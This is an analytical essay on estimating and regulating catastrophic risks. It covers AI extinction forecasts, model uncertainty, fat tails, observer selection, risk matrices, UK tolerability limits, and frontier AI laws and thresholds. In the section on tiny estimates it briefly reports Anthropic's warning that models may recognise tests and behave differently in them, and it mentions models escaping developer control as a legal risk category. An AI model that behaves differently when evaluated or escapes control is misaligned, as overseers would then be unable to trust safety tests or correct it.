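Reporters often leave out the definitions. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) begins with a one-in-five chance of harm that "could kill millions" and doesn't mention there that a large financial loss would also count. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that he saw a greater than 10% chance of AI killing everyone "within the next decade". The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes this correctly, but its summary changes it to "this decade", which could mean by 2030. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, makes the same change while arguing that the estimate is not based on data.

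Other researchers' personal estimates are even harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

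### Should governments use these probabilities?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They accept that a unique event can be given a probability, but argue that a government which restricts people's freedom has to be able to justify the number to those who disagree with it. An insurer can point to thousands of similar drivers, and an astronomer can work out the chance of a huge asteroid strike from the frequency of small ones and the physics of impacts. For extinction from AI, they argue, there are neither similar past cases nor a reliable theory, so the estimates are guesses.

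Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the correct probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score higher.

That number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, most of them about fairly likely events. If both answered the same questions, and every event had a true chance below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough. A research institute could collect that many about rare events in general, but not about AI catastrophes, so the objection still holds in a weaker form.

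Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and those who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules impose an unlimited penalty for assigning zero probability to an event that then happens, which encourages forecasters to give higher estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate, but leave these aside because people use high estimates to justify restrictions.

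The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) argues that critics who don't want estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe to guide policy misunderstand Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability can express a degree of belief without any past cases to count. This reply is weak because the critics already accept such probabilities in principle. They object that nobody has given good enough reasons for these particular estimates.

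Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that policymakers have to judge the risk somehow, and that words such as "negligible" hide what people believe. Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus and previously for FRI, gives the example of two people who put the risk at one in a million and at 10%. The first thinks it 1% likely that AI will help someone black out the American power grid for a day, and the second thinks it 80% likely. If such an attack happened, she suggests, the first might raise their estimate of the risk to one in a thousand and the second to 10.2%.

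Her sceptic's numbers can't all be right. If the attack had a 1% chance and catastrophe had a one-in-a-million chance, the risk of catastrophe after the attack could be at most one in 10,000, even if every catastrophe involved such an attack. But this rather supports her case, because nobody could have found the mistake if the sceptic had only called the risk "negligible" and later "worrying".

Hickman also argues that changes in forecasts are useful. On Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, and the invasion began on 24 February. Governments could have learned from that rise. But wars are common enough for forecasters to learn from previous ones, and the outcome was known within two weeks of the 70% forecast. The closest equivalent for AI is forecasting its progress. Epoch AI's *How well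 did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that the median forecast was mostly accurate on tests related to AI research. Three-quarters of the same forecasters gave extremely bad outcomes from advanced AI more than a 10% chance, but their accuracy on test scores doesn't show whether those estimates are right.

Estimates of how much a particular change would affect the risk may be more useful than an overall figure. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Both numbers might be wrong, but testers can check whether a model has such an ability, so a government could decide in advance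 how to respond when one does. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a similar use of forecasts when they recommend predicting AI's capabilities and economic effects.

They are less cautious about their own recommendations, saying that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. In a comment on the essay at the site then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. This is a political principle, and a reader could instead hold that developers should have to show that their products are safe.

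Narayanan and Kapoor limit their objection to public policy and allow that forecasts may help companies with private decisions. This seems right for an insurer setting aside capital, because the insurer suffers if its estimate is wrong. The exception is harder to accept for a frontier AI developer deciding whether to release a model, since much of the harm from a bad estimate would fall on people outside the company. Those people have as much reason as any citizen to ask how the estimate was made.

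## Why estimates of very small probabilities are unreliable

Engineers and physicists often report very small probabilities, which organisations use to argue that an activity is safe. Westinghouse, for example, puts the chance of core damage in its AP1000 reactor at 1 in 2 million a year, far below most forecasts of an AI catastrophe. Nobody can confirm such a number from experience within a lifetime. The smaller the calculated probability, the more the chance of an error in the calculation matters.

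### When the argument is wrong

Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a 1 in a billion chance of destroying the Earth. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the chance of disaster only if the physicists' argument is sound. **Model uncertainty** is the chance that the reasoning or model behind an estimate is itself wrong. To allow for it, let X be the disaster and A a sound argument:

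P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(X|not A) is the chance of disaster given that the argument is flawed. Suppose the chance that the argument is flawed is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is 1 in 10,000.

1. A sound argument contributes 0.999 × 1 in a billion, or almost exactly 1 in a billion.
2. A flawed argument contributes 1 in 1,000 × 1 in 10,000, or 1 in 10 million.
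3. The total is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the physicists' figure.

The physicists can't lower the total risk much by refining their calculation. Even if they cut their figure to 1 in a trillion, or proved on paper that the disaster was impossible, the total would still be about 1 in 10 million. They would have to make a flaw in their argument less likely, or find separate reasons to think the experiment is safe.

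The correction hardly affects larger estimates. The delivery company's fuel depot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploding each year, and adding 1 in 10 million makes no practical difference. Doubt can also lower an estimate. Someone who is 99.9% sure of a disaster should become less sure when they consider that the argument might be wrong. But an estimate of 1 in a billion can fall by almost nothing, so correcting nearly any mistake that matters will raise it.

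One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody has suggested how dropping a pencil could do that, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. By contrast, physicists had described particular ways a collider experiment might go wrong.

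### How often careful arguments fail

Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, because nobody notices the flaw or it isn't serious enough. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases, even though they know a mistake could kill someone. These rates are only a rough guide, since physicists may well be more careful than the average medical author, but a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw in a physics paper doesn't seem pessimistic.

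Checking the arithmetic catches only some of the mistakes in an estimate, because the model or the underlying theory can also be wrong. A calculation error destroyed NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999, when one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric ones. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an inadequate model, which left out a reaction involving lithium-7. They expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin was limited by the theory of his time. In the nineteenth century, before anyone knew that radioactivity produces heat underground, he calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, about a hundredth of its true age.

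Long arguments have more steps that could be wrong. If an argument has 30 steps and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.3%.

### The safety of particle colliders

That example comes from the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which opened in New York State in 2000. Before it opened, some people feared that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert ordinary matter on contact until it had converted the whole Earth. Physicists answered that particles from space have been colliding at higher energies for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the visible stars. One team used an argument of about 30 steps, based on such collisions, to calculate that the risk was below 1 in 500 million per year of operation.

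Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in this reasoning that its expert authors had missed. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody could have observed its destruction. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and put the risk below 1 in a trillion a year. The missed flaw supports Ord and colleagues' point, but the corrected figure was lower than the old one, so fixing the flaw did not reveal a greater risk.

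The main fear about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva was that its collisions would create a black hole. In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered with three arguments, each meant to hold if the previous one failed. Several physical theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged ones that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If they were stable and neutral, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or similar ones made by cosmic rays would already have visibly destroyed dense stars.

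Giddings and Mangano gave no probability of disaster in their paper, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano put it at less than 1 in 10⁴⁰ at a conference in Oxford. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the arguments are flawed, that figure can be right only if the chance of disaster *given a flaw* is below 1 in 10³⁷. It is hard to see what could justify so much confidence about what would happen if the physics were wrong.

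Several independent arguments make an estimate more reliable. If three each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is only 1 in a million. But as with the depot's safeguards, a common cause can make them all fail. If all three relied on the same assumption about gravity, and that assumption had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that they all fail would be about 1 in 1,000.

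### The number nobody can measure

The formula requires a value for P(X|not A), but Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it should be for the LHC. An analyst can't get it from the safety argument, because the value applies only if that argument is wrong. Past experiments don't help much either, because physicists have built too few record-breaking colliders for the rule of three to give a low upper bound.

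An analyst can still ask what else would be reasonable to believe if the argument failed. Most mistakes in a safety argument leave its conclusion true, as happened with the New York collider, and other evidence, such as the survival of dense stars, might remain. These are reasons to choose a low value for P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, but they don't determine how low. Ord and colleagues give an example with a calculated risk of 1 in a billion and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw. They set P(X|not A) at 1 in 1,000, which gives a total risk of about 1 in a million. Setting it at 1 in a billion would return the original figure, so the result can change by a factor of a thousand depending on a value that can't be measured.

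This makes the formula a poor way to calculate the true risk, but it is useful for testing someone else's confidence in an estimate. Anyone who claims that a risk is 1 in a billion should be able to explain why disaster would still be extremely unlikely even if their main argument failed. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculation independently, checking the method against smaller and more common accidents, and assigning a team of critics to argue that the danger is real.

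These checks would be useful in a company too. A bank might calculate from its risk model that its chance of failing is 1 in 100,000 a year. But if there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong, and the bank's chance of failing would then be 1 in 100, its overall chance of failing is about 1 in 9,000. Unlike the physicists, the bank can look up how often banks with well-regarded models have failed.

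### Fat tails

The main source of model uncertainty is often how quickly the analyst assumes that probability falls as losses get larger. It falls extremely fast in a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve that describes people's heights fairly well, but in a fat-tailed distribution it falls slowly enough for extreme events to dominate the total loss.

Two hypothetical companies have similar losses in ordinary years, and each has a 1 in 740 chance that its losses in a given year exceed the average by more than $300 million. The first company's losses follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of $100 million. The second company's large losses follow a power law, in which the probability falls to a quarter each time the size of the loss doubles.

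| Loss above the average | Normal distribution | Fat-tailed distribution |
|---|---|---|
| More than $300 million | 1 in 740 | 1 in 740 |
| More than $600 million | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 3,000 |
| More than $1 billion | 1 in 130 billion trillion | 1 in 8,200 |

Thirty years of accounts would probably not be enough to tell the companies apart, since each has a 96% chance of going that long without a loss above $300 million. An analyst who chose the normal distribution because it fitted the record would underestimate the chance of a $600 million loss by a factor of more than 300,000.

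On 19 October 1987, American share prices fell by about 23%. The standard deviation of daily price changes is normally about 1%, so this was a fall of roughly 23 standard deviations. That would be practically impossible if price changes followed a normal distribution, so they evidently don't.

A tail can also become fat because analysts don't know how spread out the losses are. Suppose a company estimates its average loss and standard deviation from only five years of results. If both estimates were exactly right and losses followed a normal distribution, the chance of a loss six standard deviations above the average would be 1 in a billion. But five results could easily misrepresent the spread, and the standard statistical correction for this raises the chance to about 1 in 370. More data would lower that chance, although the corrected curve has a fat tail for any finite number of observations.

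### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman applied this result to climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He argued that the worst possibilities, however unlikely, could outweigh everything else in an economic assessment.

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 billion, a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing $2 billion, a 1 in 4,000 chance of losing $4 billion, and so on without end. Each possibility adds $1 million to the expected loss, so the total has no limit.

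Weitzman's version combines a fat tail with the economists' assumption that a dollar is worth more to people who have less. With the degree of risk aversion he thought plausible, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose spending has halved, and 10,000 times as much to someone whose spending has fallen by 99%. If nobody knows how spread out the possible outcomes are, this value rises faster than the probability falls as the losses get larger. The expected value of an extra dollar in the future is then infinite, and society should apparently give up nearly everything to remove the danger. Weitzman called this the **dismal theorem**.

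He didn't think people should actually do this. To get a finite answer, he assumed that consumption could not fall below some minimum, which he linked to how much people would pay to keep civilisation from ending. With one value for civilisation, the minimum came to about 1% of today's consumption. With a value ten times higher, it was about 0.1%, and an extra dollar at that level is worth a hundred times as much as at 1%. An economist's advice could therefore depend mainly on the value placed on civilisation, which nobody knows how to measure.

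Weitzman averaged 22 studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide and allowed for methane released by thawing ground. He estimated a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming over about two centuries and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, but called these "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He developed the objection in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). The theorem requires both a fat tail and harm that grows without limit, quickly enough to outpace the falling probability. Taken literally, its assumptions imply that the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of it hitting the Earth were 1 in 10²⁰. In practice, societies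 accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them would cost too much.

Nordhaus also thought evidence could limit the tail. Antarctic ice records covering 400,000 years suggested to him that doubling carbon dioxide could not warm the planet by more than about 12°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has since narrowed the range considerably. In 2021 it judged that doubling would very likely cause 2°C to 5°C of warming, although this estimate leaves out some of the slow feedbacks that worried Weitzman.

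He then examined economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Severe collapses were common, but their frequency fell fast enough with severity to keep the expected loss finite, unless people were about twice as averse to risk as Weitzman had assumed. This result is less reassuring about a worldwide disaster, because a ruined country can trade with its neighbours, receive aid and send its people abroad, which would be impossible if every country collapsed together.

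Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, had already answered the complaint about infinity. Economists can remove the infinity by capping the damage or cutting off the tail of the probability distribution, but the result then depends on where they set the limit. He added that most decisions don't have this problem, because the possible loss is limited from the start. In a restatement, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he cared much more about these basic ideas than about the particular mathematics.

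Nordhaus is more convincing about infinity, and Weitzman about how sensitive the results are. Their practical advice is also fairly similar, since Nordhaus agrees that analysts must pay careful attention to extreme events. He describes a way to test whether such events matter to a particular decision, using the example of how far from a fault line people should build. Planners could start with earthquakes that have at least a 1% chance of happening each year, then include rarer and stronger ones. If the recommended distance settles at 100 metres, they can ignore the remaining possibilities, but if it keeps growing, the answer depends mainly on the rarest earthquakes.

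A firm's owners have the kind of limited exposure that Weitzman describes. Shareholders in the $300 million delivery company can lose no more than $300 million, whether the explosion does $800 million of damage or $8 billion, but no such limit protects the people who live near the depot. A fat tail makes the firm's failure more likely, but it can't make the owners' expected loss infinite.

### Observer selection

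The Earth has survived since the LHC began high-energy collisions in 2010, but this is limited evidence that the collisions were safe, because nobody would have been alive to observe the alternative. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this **observer selection** also distorts estimates of natural disasters. People estimate the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes by counting past events, but they can only do so on a planet where those events didn't kill everyone, so they will tend to underestimate how often such disasters happen.

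Suppose that 200 of 1,000 inhabited planets have a huge volcanic eruption in a given period, and that half of these eruptions kill everything. Scientists on the 900 planets that still have inhabitants will find 100 eruptions among them. They will estimate the rate at 11%, although the true rate is 20%.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) accepts that survivors see fewer eruptions than average but denies that their estimates need correcting. Survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare, since inhabitants are less likely to survive on planets with frequent eruptions, and he argues that the two effects cancel out.

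Suppose scientists find that their planet had one eruption in nine periods, and that half of all eruptions are fatal. The chance that a planet survives with exactly this record is 15% if the true eruption rate is 20% per period, and 19% if it is 11%. The record therefore favours the lower rate, which is also the rate the scientists observed. If they consider only planets that have survived, the chance of this record becomes 39% at the higher rate and 33% at the lower, so the record favours the higher rate. The disagreement is therefore about whether to count survival as evidence or assume it.

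Thomas argues that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, including the fact that they are alive. He compares this to tossing a coin near a dog that sometimes barks when it sees heads. If the dog never barks, someone who has already counted the heads learns nothing more about the coin. A fatal eruption corresponds to a bark in the calculation. The online essay *Against Anthropic Shadow* makes a similar argument using the colour of a planet's sky.

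Defenders of the correction can argue that in a universe with enough planets, some would have living observers even if most were destroyed early, so the existence of observers *somewhere* is poor evidence that disasters are rare. Thomas replies in effect that we have more specific evidence, which is that this planet survived. Philosophers still disagree about how to reason from one's own existence, but his argument is strong enough that nobody should raise an estimate for this reason without explaining why survival doesn't count as evidence that disasters are rare.

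Scientists can avoid part of the dispute by using records that would exist whether or not anyone on Earth had survived, such as craters on the Moon. Even if Thomas is right, the LHC's few years of operation provide almost no evidence about whether the yearly risk is 1 in a million or 1 in a billion.

Observer selection in this strict sense doesn't affect estimates of how likely a firm is to fail, because other people are still there to record the failure. A consultant who studied only today's banks would miss Barings, but could correct the mistake by adding failed banks to the sample.

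### Risk and deep uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't. A casino knows the odds on its roulette wheel, but not the probability that the government will ban gambling. Under **deep uncertainty**, experts can't agree on which model to use, so they have no shared way of working out the probabilities. More data may not resolve the disagreement, because the experts also disagree about which data are relevant.

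Paul (2022), in *Surviving Meltdowns That Cannot Be Prevented*, applies Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty to companies. A firm may know the likely range of exchange rates over the next 90 days from past movements. It can imagine oil at $300 a barrel without knowing how likely that is. It can't estimate the chance of an event that nobody there has imagined. Paul calls not having imagined the event a failure of imagination, and contrasts it with a failure of nerve, in which people ignore a danger they could have known about. Storms flooded California's Central Valley in 1862, and the US Geological Survey expects such storms every 150 to 200 years. A Californian company that leaves them out of its plans therefore shows a failure of nerve. Paul thinks firms should treat these overlooked dangers as unknown too, instead of ignoring them. But the storms are not a case of deep uncertainty,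 because their past frequency gives a rough probability.

When experts disagree deeply, an average of their estimates may be misleading. Suppose one model puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in 100 and another puts it at 1 in 10 million. Weighting them equally produces about 1 in 200, while putting a 1% weight on the first model produces about 1 in 10,000. The result depends almost entirely on how much weight the analyst gives the more pessimistic model, which is what the experts disagree about.

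### Tiny estimates and AI

Most published estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are not tiny. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) calls the probabilities people claim "very far from tiny", and argues that AI therefore has little to do with the worry that anyone could demand action by describing a sufficiently terrible disaster, however improbable.

Doubts about the reasoning can therefore lower an estimate of AI risk as well as raise it. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at 50%, but thinks there is a 30% chance that the argument fails, in which case the risk would be 1%. The formula gives about 35%. The same kind of doubt would raise a sceptic's estimate of 1 in a million.

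The warning about tiny estimates is most relevant to developers' claims that a particular model is safe. A developer might put the chance of a catastrophe from its new model at 1 in a million. But if there is a 1 in 100 chance that its tests missed a dangerous ability, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe in that case, the total chance is about 11 in a million. Anthropic has warned that its models may recognise tests and behave differently in them, in which case the test results can't rule out such a miss.

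Fat tails are a plausible problem for AI, and Nordhaus lists "robotic enslavement" among the extreme events that deserve attention. But nobody has a long record of AI accidents that would show how quickly probability falls as losses grow. The dismal theorem concerns losses to the whole world, so it would apply only to the worst AI disasters, and only if Weitzman's assumptions held for them.

Deep uncertainty is the more serious difficulty, because experts disagree about whether AI systems will seek power and whether people could stop them. Reviewers of Carlsmith's argument gave overall probabilities ranging from less than 1 in a million to more than 3 in 4. The average of those two extremes is about 38% if they have equal weight, but less than 1% if the higher estimate has a weight of 1 in 100.

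## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

An organisation decides whether to take a risk by comparing its estimate of the risk with criteria. These may be colours on a grid, a maximum yearly chance of a given number of deaths, or a description of capabilities that an AI model must not have unless extra safeguards are in place. The criteria depend partly on what people value, so it matters who sets them and who can change them.

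### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with a few bands of likelihood as rows, such as "rare" to "frequent", and a few bands of severity as columns, such as "negligible" to "catastrophic". The matrix's designer gives each square a rating in advance, such as red or green. A team then decides which square a hazard belongs in and reads off the rating. Red might mean that someone must act at once, and green that the existing controls are enough.

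*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that rating risks with a matrix can place a smaller risk above a larger one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) describes Cox's example, in which a matrix from an American military safety standard is used to rate two fuel leaks. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the other spills 10 pounds once a week.

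1. Both leaks arguably happen often enough to go in the highest frequency band.
2. An ounce of fuel counts as negligible, so the first leak gets a medium rating. Ten pounds counts as marginal or critical, so the second gets a high one.
3. The first leak actually spills 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second.

The matrix gives wrong results because its top frequency band has no upper limit, so events that happen five times an hour get the same frequency rating as events that happen once a week.

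Cox also found that matrices can do worse than chance when more severe hazards tend to be less frequent. Suppose a company's matrix splits yearly probability at 50% and losses at $50 million. It rates a hazard low if it is in the lower half of both scales, and medium if it is in the upper half of only one. A 40% chance of losing $35 million gets a low rating, although the expected loss is $14 million. A 10% chance of losing $65 million gets a medium rating, with an expected loss of only $6.5 million. If all the company's hazards follow this pattern, with the loss falling by $1 million for each extra percentage point of probability, every medium hazard has a smaller expected loss than every low one, and the company would set better priorities by choosing at random.

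This second reversal is a mistake only if expected loss is the right measure, and it isn't for a company that could survive losing $35 million but not $65 million. The fuel leaks are a clearer example of a mistake, because in both cases the harm is the total amount of fuel spilled.

Risk matrices have problems besides reversals. Cox calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. Very different risks can share a square. The UK's risk register, for example, gave the same score for deaths to any disaster with more than about 1,000 deaths. Two people may also rate the same hazard differently because the bands are open to interpretation.

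Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested the criticism on 12 infections that people can catch from blood transfusions. The more severe infections were much rarer, which is the pattern Cox warned about. The matrix still put the real infections in a sensible order, although its low category included risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. It ranked a smaller risk above a larger one only when the researchers added four invented hazards that fitted the trend in the data. They concluded that organisations should keep using matrices to inform decisions, but should not let them drive those decisions.

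The test was undemanding because none of the real infections fell into the matrix's two highest categories. The defence is still reasonable for what matrices do best, which is helping people from different departments discuss the same list and separate the obviously serious hazards from the trivial ones. A matrix is much less suitable for deciding whether a catastrophe is rare enough to accept, because that depends on differences between risks that its widest bands group together.

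### The UK's limits on the risk of death

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, uses numbers for some of these decisions. It published its tolerability framework in 1988, and HSE still relies on it. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) gives a full account, which divides risks into three regions:

- A risk is **unacceptable** if it gives a worker more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying each year, or a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance. The activity must become safer or stop, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it.
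- A risk is **broadly acceptable** if the chance is below about 1 in a million a year. HSE would not usually ask for more precautions unless they are reasonably practicable.
- Between these limits a risk is **tolerable**, but only if the organisation has made it as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP.

HSE designed the framework to combine different moral ideas. The upper limit protects individuals no matter how much everyone else would gain from exposing them to danger. Below that limit, decisions depend mainly on weighing costs against benefits, and good engineering practice applies throughout.

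An accident that kills many people at once can be intolerable even when the risk to each person is small. A separate HSE guideline therefore treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The guideline covers a single major industrial activity, such as a chemical site beside a housing estate. It is not a legal limit, and HSE warns that it may not be valid for very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

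Suppose the delivery company's fuel depot is in Britain, and an explosion would kill 50 of its neighbours. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 1,000 a year, which is five times the guideline. A neighbour who is at home half the time has a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying each year, which is also too high. If the company hires a separate contractor to maintain the safety switch, the chance of an explosion falls to about 1 in 10,000 and the neighbour's risk to 1 in 20,000. Both risks are then tolerable, provided the company has done everything else reasonably practicable.

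To test this, the company has to ask what more it could do and why it hasn't done it. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for major chemical and fuel sites and since withdrawn, says an operator must adopt a sensible measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. It valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. An extra alarm that halved the depot's risk would prevent 50 × 1/20,000 = 0.0025 deaths a year, or 0.05 over 20 years, a benefit of about £82,500, so the company would have to fit the alarm if it cost £50,000. The guidance mentions a suggestion that operators near the intolerable limit should spend up to ten times the benefit, so a £1 million alarm would probably be too expensive if saving lives were its only benefit. It is unclear whether the company would have to fit a £300,000 alarm, because HSE never settled how the multiple should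 rise with the risk. Avoided property damage would also count as a benefit.

### Curves of frequency against deaths

The 50-death guideline is one point on an **F-N curve**, which shows how often an activity is likely to kill N or more people. The withdrawn guidance extended it to other death tolls by assuming that an accident ten times as deadly should be ten times as rare. That gives a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for 100 deaths and 1 in 100,000 for 1,000. The Netherlands has used a steeper line, on which an accident ten times as deadly must be a hundred times as rare. The two lines reflect different moral judgments about whether a thousand deaths in one accident are worse than a thousand in separate accidents.

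The shallower line also permits a fat-tailed risk. At a site exactly on the line, expected deaths would be about the same from accidents that kill 10 to 100 people, 100 to 1,000 people, and 1,000 to 10,000 people. For a fuel depot, the number of people living nearby limits the total. For a danger with no such limit, each tenfold increase in the possible death toll would add the same amount to the expected deaths.

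HSE's 50-death figure came from a study of the oil and chemical plants on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. Parliament discussed the study, and ministers decided that the risk from the plants, after improvements, was just tolerable. Some experts had doubted that the public could use such figures. HSE replied, in its earlier document on nuclear power, that many people were worried about industrial risks and ought to have an accurate account of them.

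In practice the limits rarely affect decisions, because most British industries are already much safer than the limits require. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for adventure centres, although the historical death rate was low. The limits also apply to each site separately, so a hundred sites exactly at the guideline would together have an accident with 50 or more deaths about once every 50 years.

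### Whether AI laws set a probability limit

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. It covers any "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to such an incident by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. The law doesn't specify how probable a risk must be to count as material, and it sets no limit on how often such incidents may happen.

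SB 53 requires large developers to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer has chosen for judging whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how the developer has decided to respond. California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but the law does not require the framework to keep the risk below any particular level.

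New York came closer to setting a limit. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. But the bill did not specify how probable such harm had to be, so courts would have had to decide what was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's.

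The European Union's AI Act requires measures that are proportionate to a risk's severity and probability. Its Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, goes further than the American laws. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk by what a model can do, and may add estimates of risk. They must justify the tiers, leave a safety margin, and proceed with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. The code sets no maximum probability either, and developers choose the criteria, although the EU's AI Office can examine their reasoning. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code does not define the "state of the art" risk modelling it requires, and that experts disagree about what it is.

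Forecasts suggest how much difference a limit like HSE's would make. The Forecasting Research Institute panel put the chance of an AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050 at 62%. Spread evenly over the years, that is about 4% a year, or 200 times HSE's guideline for one industrial site. The comparison is unfair to any single developer, because the forecast covers AI use worldwide and includes financial losses. But someone would have to divide an industry-wide limit among developers and models, and none of these laws does so.

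### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of limit that a developer could use. A **risk threshold** is a limit on the probability of a harm of a given size. Under American aviation guidance, for example, failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. A **capability threshold** is a level of AI ability that calls for specified safeguards once reached.

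The two can work together. Suppose a government decides that a new model may add at most 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills more than 50 people, and analysts expect ten groups a year to try to use the model for such an attack.

1. A model that can explain standard laboratory methods raises each group's chance of success by 1 in 100,000. Ten groups add 1 in 10,000 to the risk, which is within the limit.
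2. A model that can also work out why an experiment failed raises each group's chance by 1 in 1,000. Ten groups add 1 in 100, ten times the limit.
3. The ability to diagnose failed experiments therefore becomes the capability threshold. A model that has it needs safeguards that stop at least nine groups in ten.

If a hundred groups tried instead of ten, the first model would already be at the limit, and the second would need safeguards that stop 99% of them. Nobody has good data on how many such groups there are.

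Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in risk thresholds. Thresholds apply directly to the harm society cares about, and the same threshold can cover both cyberattacks and biological weapons, so a company is less likely to spend heavily on one danger and neglect a worse one. Setting a threshold in advance also makes it harder for managers to decide afterwards that whatever risk they have found is acceptable. The threshold can stay in place while safeguards improve.

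The main objection to risk thresholds is that a company has to compare them with estimates of AI risk, which are unreliable. A fixed limit also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. An insurer that calculates its own capital requirement has the same incentive, which is why its supervisor has to approve the model it uses.

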